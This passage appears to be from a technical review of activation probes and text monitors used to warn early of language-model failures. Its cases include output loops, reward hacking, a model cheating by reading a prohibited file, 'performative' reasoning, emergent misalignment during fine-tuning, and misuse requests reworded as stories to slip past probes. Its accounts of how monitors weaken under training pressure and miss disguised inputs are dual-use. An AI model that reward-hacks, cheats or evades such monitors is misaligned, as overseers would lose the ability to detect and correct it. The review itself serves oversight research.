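How early the first alarm comes depends heavily on the budget. At 1%, the median first alarm comes after the onset in all three models, by 38 tokens for Apertus, 250 for Llama and 300 for Mistral. At 10%, it comes 253 tokens before the onset for Apertus and 368 before for Llama, but still 57 after for Mistral. The warning of about 1,500 tokens in *Circular Reasoning* came with far more false alarms, with false-positive rates between 24% and 34% according to De Negri and colleagues.

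The probes also warned less often on competitive programming and medical questions, which the team had kept out of training. The share of caught loops with an early alarm fell from 59% to 20% for Llama and from 26% to 12% for Mistral. But false alarms also fell, to below 1% of healthy responses. The early-warning rates are close to those on familiar material with a 1% false-alarm budget (18% for Llama and 8% for Mistral). The probes may simply give lower scores on unfamiliar material. If so, setting the threshold on similar prompts would recover some of the warnings.

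### Why AUROC hides the difference

The AUROC for whole responses doesn't measure how early a probe fires, because it uses only each response's highest token score. In a loop, that score usually comes long after the onset. The probes in the table have AUROCs of 0.9994, 0.9986 and 0.9916, although one of them mostly fires too late. Even the alarm that fires only at the token limit has an AUROC of at least 0.9988 in every model.

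De Negri and colleagues showed this by shuffling the token scores within each response. The highest score and the AUROC stayed the same, but about 95% of the first alarms now came before the onset. Choosing a probe by AUROC is therefore risky. Another measure is how many of the last 256 tokens before the onset a probe flags. Across 27 ways of training a probe for Apertus, the test ranking by this measure had a correlation of only 0.33 with the validation ranking by AUROC, but 0.94 with the validation ranking by the same measure.

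The same problem has arisen in hospitals. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of a widely used sepsis model that had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than chance, for predictions made before clinicians had begun to test or treat for it.

### Alarms that need no activations

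The study compares the probes with six rules that use only the output. Three measure repetition in the text, two measure how confidently the model predicts each token, and one fires at the token limit. The next table gives the share of all loops for which an alarm fired before the onset, which is the share of loops caught multiplied by the share of caught loops that were caught early.

| Alarm, 5% budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
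|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Repeated word sequences in a long window | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| Repeated tokens in a long window | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Number of times the latest sequence has occurred | 14% | 24% | 6% |
| Low entropy | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| High probability of the written tokens | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Token limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 8% | 10% | 6% |

The confidence rules do badly because a model becomes confident only after the onset, once it is repeating an earlier passage. The two best rules use windows of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, so they measure how repetitive the whole response has been so far. Responses that end in a loop are apparently often repetitive long before the loop starts.

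De Negri and colleagues conclude that none of the six rules warns much more often than random alarms. This is true on their measure, which counts only loops that set off an alarm. But random alarms go off in only about a third of the loops, and when all loops are counted, the two best text rules warn about three to four times as often. With a 10% budget, the repeated-tokens rule gives a median warning of 63 tokens on Llama, compared with 368 for the probe.

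The probe's advantage over the best text rule ranges from about 6 percentage points for Mistral to 38 for Apertus. These figures probably overstate what the activations add, because the probes were trained on between 567 and 1,668 labelled loops per model, whereas the rules have no learned weights, only settings such as the window length. It would be fairer to compare the probes with a classifier trained on the text and token probabilities, using the same labels.

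### What happens in 10,000 responses

Even with false alarms limited to 5% of healthy responses, most alarms would be false, because healthy responses far outnumber loops. In the test data, 3.2% of Apertus's responses looped, so 10,000 responses would contain 320 loops and 9,680 healthy responses. The probe would catch all 320 loops, 211 of them before the onset, but it would also raise 484 false alarms. Of the 804 alarms, 40% would be true and 26% would be both true and early.

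The next table repeats the calculation for each model, using loop rates of 7.8% for Llama and 8.6% for Mistral. The last column shows what share of the alarms that go off when no loop has started are followed by a loop.

| Model and budget | Loops | Caught | Caught before the onset | False alarms | Warnings that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 5% | 320 | 320 | 211 | 484 | 30% |
| Llama, 5% | 780 | 780 | 463 | 461 | 50% |
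| Mistral, 5% | 860 | 851 | 223 | 457 | 33% |
| Apertus, 1% | 320 | 314 | 134 | 97 | 58% |
| Llama, 1% | 780 | 757 | 139 | 92 | 60% |
| Mistral, 1% | 860 | 765 | 60 | 91 | 40% |

The measured false-alarm rates were slightly above the budgets, at 5.2% to 5.6% for the larger budget and 1.2% to 1.5% for the smaller. The smaller budget makes each warning more reliable, but it reduces the number of loops Llama's probe warns of early from 463 to 139.

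When failures are rarer, a much smaller share of warnings are correct. If one response in 1,000 failed and the Apertus probe worked as well as it does on loops, a 5% budget would give about 7 correct early warnings and 500 false alarms in 10,000 responses, so about 1.4% of the warnings would be correct.

### Predictions before the first token

The three models in the PREWARN study are too close in size to show whether the lead in tokens changes with model size. Three studies that do vary size test the earliest possible warning, a prediction from the prompt's activations before the model writes anything. In each, a larger model can improve the probe's score without increasing the probe's advantage over the output.

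Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to predict what the model would do. For example, the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, and the probe predicted its choice. They set a confidence threshold on validation data so that at least 90% of the predictions above it were right. Below the threshold, the probe made no prediction and the model answered as usual. Across 27 classification datasets, this method reduced computation by 65% on average with Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

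The same method predicted whether the model would decline to answer. The probe made confident predictions for 83% of a set of harmless and malicious requests, but for only 15% and 44% of two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. More than 90% of its confident predictions were right in each case. The difference could be because the wording of a malicious request may reveal much about whether the model will decline. The probes did little better than chance at predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, and they were less accurate when the model wrote a long response.

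In Llama 3 models of 3B, 8B and 70B, the probes predicted the models' behaviour more accurately as size increased. Ashok and May see this as a sign that the method will suit even larger models. But they don't compare the probes with a behavioural readout at each size, such as the answer the model gives when it has to choose immediately, without an explanation. Larger models may also be better at choosing this way, so the probes' advantage could shrink even as their accuracy rises.

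#### Stated confidence and the wording of the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compare a linear probe with an output measure in *No Answer Needed*. They asked six models open-ended questions and used the activations at the end of each question to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe is the difference between a model's average activation on questions it got right and on those it got wrong. They trained it on trivia questions, then tested it on new trivia, three other sets of factual questions, simple arithmetic and GSM8K.

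The behavioural readout was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. The team also trained a classifier on embeddings of the question's text from a separate model, without access to the activations. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the six test sets for the two pairs of models that differ most in size.

| Model | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text | Probe minus confidence | Probe minus text |
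|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.722 | 0.527 | 0.642 | 0.194 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.753 | 0.674 | 0.601 | 0.079 | 0.152 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.737 | 0.600 | 0.641 | 0.138 | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.746 | 0.561 | 0.613 | 0.185 | 0.133 |

The probe improves slightly with size in both pairs, but its lead over stated confidence falls by more than half in the Llama pair and grows in the Qwen pair. For Llama, the lead shrinks on all six test sets, and on simple arithmetic the 70B model's stated confidence beats the probe (0.913 against 0.835). A ceiling effect does not explain the drop in Llama's average lead, because the averages are well below 1 and the lead also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.85 to 0.39.

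Neither pair of models differs only in size. The 8B Llama is a base model, while the 70B is a later version trained to follow instructions. The 8B model's stated confidence has an AUROC within 0.002 of 0.5 on four of the six test sets, which suggests that it cannot use the confidence scale. Much of its probe's lead could therefore come from the answer format, as with the small models in the mythology study. In the Qwen pair, DeepSeek trained the larger model on long written reasoning, but in the experiment it had to answer without any. That could explain why its stated confidence is worse than the smaller model's.

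The probe's lead over the text classifier, which sees only the question, grows with model size in both pairs. Part of the growth comes from the text classifier's lower scores on arithmetic for the larger models, but the lead also grows without that test set. A larger model's activations therefore seem to add more information beyond the question's text, even in Llama, where the model's stated confidence catches up with the probe. The text classifier was trained only on trivia, and there it beat the probe in every model except the 70B Llama.

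On GSM8K the probe was at or close to chance in every model, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal for factual questions does not carry over to mathematical reasoning. For factual questions, a developer would still want to know how the probe compares with the probability the model assigns to its own answer. This probability is a finer measure than a percentage stated by the model, but it is available only once the model starts to answer.

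#### A better probe in Pythia

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested Pythia models on unfinished statements such as "The director of the movie Inception is". A linear probe on the final token predicted whether the model could recall the fact. The researchers counted a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. A fact can therefore count as known even if the model would write a wrong answer.

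| Pythia model | Probe, AUROC | Probe, accuracy | Accuracy of the baseline | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
| 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |

The probe's gain over the baseline rises with every step in model size, but the probe's accuracy does not. The gain grows because larger models know more of the facts, which makes the two classes more even and lowers the baseline. Tamoyan and colleagues take the growing gain as evidence that larger models encode this information more robustly. The AUROC, which does not depend on class balance, jumps between 70M and 1.4B and then stays level. This looks like the threshold and plateau in the binding study, although the test included no model between those two sizes.

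The study includes no behavioural readout, so its results cannot show whether the probe's lead changes as models grow. The labels come from the model's output probabilities, but a monitor could not calculate them because it would not have the correct answer. The obvious readout to compare with the probe is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which a monitor could calculate without the correct answer or the activations.

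### Decoding an answer before the reasoning reveals it

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, which leaves more time for a warning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how early one can tell which answer a model will give. It tested DeepSeek-R1 (671B parameters) and GPT-OSS (120B) on two multiple-choice exams. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that often need several steps of reasoning.

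They cut the reasoning off at many points and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from what came before:

- A probe predicts the answer from the activations.
- Forced answering makes the model choose immediately, using the probabilities of the four options.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and names the answer it points to, or replies "N/A" if the text does not yet indicate one.

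Ordinary linear probes were near chance here. The authors explain that a single token's activation is unlikely to contain the answer at every point in a long text. They instead used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's activation and predict from the weighted combination. The results therefore do not show what a linear probe on one token could do, although Ashok and May's probes did predict final answers from a fixed position at the end of the prompt.

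#### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor matched their accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in an answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor gain accuracy as the reasoning goes on. A difference near 0 means they improve at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty had a much weaker effect.

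The authors call the reasoning on easy questions "performative", because the model goes on writing as if it had not settled on an answer. But the text monitor could reply "N/A", so it had less reason to work out the answer itself. Strong models get most MMLU questions right, so a monitor that answered the question itself would often predict DeepSeek-R1's choice before seeing any reasoning. The gap therefore shows that the text does not yet state the answer, but not that only the activations reveal it. This problem is greatest on easy questions, where the gap is largest.

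A text monitor's score also depends on which model reads the text. *Reasoning Theater* uses a fast commercial model as its monitor. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), which tries to detect answers determined by a hint in the prompt, uses the small GPT-5-nano. A stronger monitor could reduce the probes' measured lead even if the model under test stayed the same.

#### Two opposite trends with size

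To study the effect of model size, Boppana and colleagues added four smaller models of 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters, all Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from R1. They used only MMLU-Redux, because GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the smaller models.

The probe's lead over the text monitor grew with model size, particularly in the first half of the reasoning. In the 1.5B model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. In the 671B model, it was accurate almost immediately, though the monitor also caught up faster than in the smaller models. But the probe's lead over forced answering shrank with model size. In the smaller models, the probe improved during the reasoning but forced answers barely did. The paper suggests that small models may perform badly when interrupted and told to answer.

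The two trends are consistent if larger models settle on an answer earlier and are also better at stating it when asked. As models grow, a probe would then become more useful to a developer who can only read the reasoning and less useful to one who can interrupt the model and ask for its answer.

The evidence for either trend is limited. The probes for the 7B, 14B and 32B models performed similarly, so the trend in how early an answer is readable rests mostly on the 1.5B and 671B models. The 671B model also differs from the others in architecture and training. A fixed exam is easier for a larger model, so difficulty falls as size increases. The 671B model's results on GPQA-Diamond suggest that harder questions might remove much of its probe's early lead.

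#### From a share of the reasoning to tokens

Boppana and colleagues measure time as a share of the reasoning, so their curves do not show the probe's lead in tokens. The closest figures come from stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe is confident enough. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

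Saving a smaller share of tokens can still give a longer warning if hard questions produce longer reasoning. For example, if an easy question took 1,000 tokens and a hard one took 5,000, the savings would be 680 and 2,500 tokens. These savings are measured to the end of the reasoning, but the probe's lead over a text monitor ends when the monitor can identify the answer, which is usually earlier.

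An early answer is also not a warning of failure, because the probe predicts which option the model will choose, whether it is right or wrong. Applying PREWARN's method to the same responses could give a lead in tokens that is comparable across model sizes. The experimenter would fix an error rate for the probe, for forced answering and for the text monitor, then record the token at which each first identifies the final answer. Choosing questions for each model so that all the models face similar difficulty would separate the effect of size from the effect of an easier test.

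## What a probe needs to serve as an early-warning instrument

PREWARN scores alarms within a single response. A developer might also want an alarm that applies a probe to each checkpoint, or to each new model, and warns that an ability or an unwanted behaviour is coming. Such an alarm needs:

- a label that the developer can define before the model shows the behaviour
- a threshold for the probe's score, fixed in advance
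- a known delay between the alarm and the behaviour
- few alarms that nothing follows

Labelled examples are hard to get because a model that has never shown a behaviour provides none. Two studies of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in a way the developers did not intend, use fixed material instead. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) builds directions for shortcut-taking, deception and evaluation awareness from pairs of general sentences, none of them about programming, and tracks these directions through training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives every checkpoint the same tasks and candidate solutions, and reads the activations just before the model assesses the solutions. Because the solutions never change, the probe cannot succeed just by detecting which exploits a checkpoint has begun to write.

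The delay and the false-alarm rate are hard to estimate for a different reason. PREWARN's false-alarm rates come from thousands of healthy responses, but each training run provides only one test of an alarm about the whole run. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of uneventful runs trigger the alarm, a developer would need 59 such runs without an alarm (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). Six runs without an alarm would only rule out rates above 39%.

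### The Pythia probes as an alarm

Suppose a developer had used Xun's probes as an alarm that sounds when the probe's AUROC reaches 0.99, to warn that the output's AUROC will later pass 0.9. In the 12B model, the alarm sounds by step 1,000 and the output passes 0.9 between steps 64,000 and 143,000, which gives at least 63,000 steps of warning, or well over 100 billion tokens of training. In the 1B model, the alarm sounds at the same checkpoint, but the output never gets past about 0.71, so the developer could not tell from the alarm at step 1,000 which model's output would pass 0.9.

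The alarm's record also depends on which event it is meant to predict. The next table shows this for the four largest models.

| Event | Alarms that the event followed | Checkpoint where the event came |
|---|---|---|
| Output AUROC reaches 0.7 | 4 of 4 | 16,000 (6.9B), 32,000 (2.8B, 12B), 143,000 (1B) |
| Output AUROC reaches 0.8 | 3 of 4 | 32,000 (6.9B), 64,000 (2.8B, 12B) |
| Output AUROC reaches 0.9 | 2 of 4 | 143,000 (2.8B, 12B) |

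For the easiest event, every alarm is correct, but the delay ranges from at most 15,000 steps in the 6.9B model to at least 63,000 in the 1B model. For the hardest event, half of the alarms are false, although the 6.9B model missed the threshold by only 0.004.

A probe that succeeds at every model size and checkpoint cannot indicate when a behaviour will appear or whether it will appear at all, however long its lead. Xun cites this consistency as the reason the data support probes as early-warning sensors "strongly and unconditionally". But someone who predicted the ability at step 1,000 of every run, without examining the model, would have had the same record.

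A measure that keeps changing after the probe saturates might do better. Between the first and last checkpoints, the component of the activations along the probe's direction grew by a factor of 3.0 in the 1B model and by factors of 46.9, 37.7 and 56.8 in the three larger models, whose outputs ended near or above 0.9. But these are totals for the whole of training, from only four models, and the activations may have grown in every direction, not just the probe's.

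### How much noise the probe withstands

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, proposes a measure for probes that have reached their maximum. The experimenter trains a linear probe as usual, then adds random noise to the test activations and increases it until the probe fails. The critical noise of a layer is

σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6

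Here h is the activation vector and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension. The experimenter tries σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, plus 30 and 100 in the extended version. If accuracy is 0.90 at σ = 1, 0.66 at 3 and 0.55 at 10, the critical noise is 10. A layer with low critical noise is fragile. Two probes can both be 95% accurate even if one separates the classes by a wider margin, and the noise test can distinguish them.

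The main experiment covers 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The probe separates morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". The next table gives averages over the model's 16 layers.

| Step | Probe accuracy | Critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.12 |
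| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.56 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.69 |

Accuracy hardly moves after step 4,000, while critical noise falls by three quarters. Most of this fall comes from changes in the size of the activations, which affects how much a given amount of noise matters, rather than from the model's encoding becoming more fragile. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same size at every checkpoint, critical noise barely changed, from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. Xun's growth factors are also sensitive to activation size.

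One result still holds after rescaling. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on writing by Darwin. The probe's accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 each time. With rescaled activations, critical noise was 1.37 after the repeated statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 after the other two texts. Rescaling removed about two thirds of the original difference, and the interval for the remaining difference between the fables and the repeated statements (0.01 to 0.91) barely excludes zero.

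Fragility can therefore reveal differences that accuracy misses, but how useful it is for early warning is unknown. The study includes no behavioural readout, so it does not show whether critical noise changes before the model's behaviour does.

The same study suggests a simpler remedy, choosing a label that the probe cannot get from single words. A classifier based on word counts reaches 0.86 on the moral and neutral sentences, which helps explain why the probe succeeds so early. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 200 pairs in which the action stays the same and its moral status depends on context, as in lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. Word counts reach only 0.63 on these pairs. The probe's average accuracy passed 0.70 at step 5,000 instead of step 1,000, so the experimenter could observe the onset. But its timing was imprecise, coming at step 4,000 twice and step 7,000 twice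 across four different splits of the pairs into training and test sets.

### Predicting a checkpoint's test scores

A probe can also learn to predict the behaviour itself. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict how often a checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B would answer a question correctly. For each question in six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, they sampled eight answers and used the share of correct ones as the label. The probe uses only the activations for the question, so the model does not have to write an answer.

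Linear probes had an average AUROC of only 0.581 for separating questions the checkpoint usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. A prediction from the model's loss on the text scored 0.580. The best design was a small transformer that reads the activations from each layer of the main model in turn. It scored 0.789 and cut evaluation time from about 47 minutes to 3.

The probe also kept most of its performance as the model trained further. When Liu and colleagues trained it at step 200,000, it scored 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 scored 0.778 on the last checkpoint, less than 0.03 higher than the probe trained more than a million steps earlier.

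Liu and colleagues describe this as forecasting the performance of future checkpoints, but the probe reads the later checkpoint's own activations, so nobody can run it until that checkpoint exists. It measures present ability quickly but gives no advance warning during training. The probe also can't be trained until the model sometimes succeeds, because before then every label is zero.

The AUROC also does not show whether the probe would detect an improvement in ability. A probe that had learned only which questions are hard could rank them about equally well at every checkpoint and miss a rise in the overall score. Liu and colleagues have no baseline that uses only the wording of the question, which would show how much of the probe's success comes from recognising difficulty. In *No Answer Needed*, such a baseline outperformed the activations on trivia in five of six models.

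To give an actual forecast, a probe would have to predict a later checkpoint's score from an earlier checkpoint's activations. The developer could fit the probe on finished training runs and test it on a new run. The probe's predictions would have to be more accurate than those made by extending the curve of past scores.

### Which moves first during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes far fewer steps than training from scratch, so experimenters can do many runs and follow an internal monitor and a behavioural test through each one. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow material, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The monitor uses a seven-dimensional description of the model's traits to predict the rate of misaligned answers at each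 checkpoint. It raises an alarm when the predicted rate first reaches 6%, and the study compares the timing of the alarm with when the observed rate first reaches 6%.

The monitor's alarm and the behaviour both occurred in 24 of 36 held-out runs. The alarm came before the behaviour in four of them, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The alarm's average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero, so neither consistently came first.

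This result is unsurprising for a monitor that estimates the current rate, since a good estimate should cross the line when the rate does. To give advance warning, the monitor would need to predict the rate at a later checkpoint or use a lower threshold. Five checkpoints set off the alarm while the observed rate was still below 6%, but all five belonged to runs that crossed the line later. The monitor raised no false alarms in runs that stayed below the line, although there were at most 12 such runs.

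No comparable count of early and late alarms appears to exist for reinforcement learning, where reward hacking occurs. However, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes the internal change it tracks as a learned precursor to reward hacking.

A developer may not need a probe's early warning during fine-tuning, because they can go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which used no probe, saved a checkpoint every five steps of a 40-step fine-tuning run on insecure code and tested each one for the intended skill and for misalignment. On average, models had gained 93% of the skill before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. A probe would be most useful where the behavioural test is too slow to run at every checkpoint, or where the model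 behaves well because it recognises the test.

### Refitting the probe to a changed model

A developer cannot reuse a probe unchanged on the next model. The probe's weights fit one layer of one network, and a model with longer activation vectors needs a probe with more weights. Even between checkpoints of the same model, the activations can drift away from the direction the probe learned.

Training a model against its own monitor makes this worse. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained models on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, where they could cheat by reading a prohibited file. Penalising the models according to a probe's reading of their activations reduced cheating to at most 0.4% of attempts, but the original probe became less reliable at some checkpoints. A newly fitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint,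 so the information was still in the activations. Refitting requires labelled examples of cheating, though, and a model that almost never cheats will produce few of them.

The layer also has to be chosen again, since the best layer moved from near the end of the network to near the start in some of Manek's larger models. The threshold has to be reset too, because a new probe's scores may be higher or lower overall, and the old threshold could then produce far more false alarms or no alarms at all.

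### Models without a readable signal

Refitting a probe works only if the new model has a signal to detect. In some models, Carmichael's probes for text-prediction errors added almost no information beyond output confidence. Carmichael treats a correlation of 0.15 or less as too weak to count when controlling only for output confidence and activation length.

Two Pythia models with equally long activation vectors show how the signal can disappear during training. At step 256, the correlation was 0.315 in the 1B model and 0.297 in the 1.4B model. Both fell below 0.15 around step 16,000. The 1B model had recovered by step 32,000 and finished at 0.246, while the 1.4B model finished at 0.106. The 1.4B model still ended up better at predicting text, so nobody could have detected the missing signal from its training loss.

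The 410M model's correlation ended up just as weak, while those of the six other sizes ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. No layer of the finished 1.4B model reached that range. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the 1.4B model's correlation on separate test data from 0.129 to 0.172, still below 0.21.

Carmichael attributes the difference within Pythia to architecture, but the number of layers and attention heads does not in general determine how strong the signal is. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of each and equally long activation vectors, yet their correlations are 0.313 and 0.093. A developer therefore has to measure the signal in each new model, separately for each label.

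If a model lacks the signal a probe detects, the probe would raise no alarm, and the developer could mistake the lack of an alarm for safety. Testing the probe on known positive cases in the new model would guard against this. If it does not flag them, its failure to flag other cases is not evidence of safety.

Even a readable signal may add little to a confidence monitor. Carmichael let a probe and a confidence monitor flag the same share of tokens and counted the errors that only the probe caught. On GPT-2 124M, where the signal is strong, these made up 10.8% of all errors when each flagged 10% of tokens. Had the probe flagged tokens at random, the figure would have been 8.1%. When each flagged 20%, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%.

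### Google's misuse probes

A probe's inputs can change even when the model does not. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its products. These probes classify prompts rather than checkpoints, but they also have to work on material unlike their training data.

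The team trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and contained an attack request among large amounts of code. The next table compares several probe designs with a prompted classifier, a language model given the text and instructions for judging it.

| Classifier | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
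|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe fails because the many harmless tokens in a long prompt drown out the few that belong to an attack. If 100 tokens of an attack each score 10 and the other 899,900 tokens each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest moving average instead finds the attack, but any stretch of harmless code can then trigger a false alarm. The selected probe uses learned weights to compute weighted averages over ten-token windows, then takes the highest average.

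Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data to work under new conditions. Their training data already included long conversations and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, but the selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

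They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, with a rule that reflects the cost of each kind of mistake. The rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. With the same weighting, the overall test error was 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The paper's text states that one of the probes outperforms all the language models, but its table of results does not show this.)

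The best results came from a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to the prompted classifier. It used a small fraction of the classifier's compute and had a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars are wide and most of them overlap.

A developer could use the same arrangement during training by running a probe, which takes little compute, on every checkpoint and a full behavioural evaluation whenever the probe's score is high or unclear. A false alarm would then lead to one extra evaluation instead of a halted training run. The developer would still need to run occasional evaluations on a fixed schedule, because a probe that no longer detects what it was trained to detect would never trigger one.
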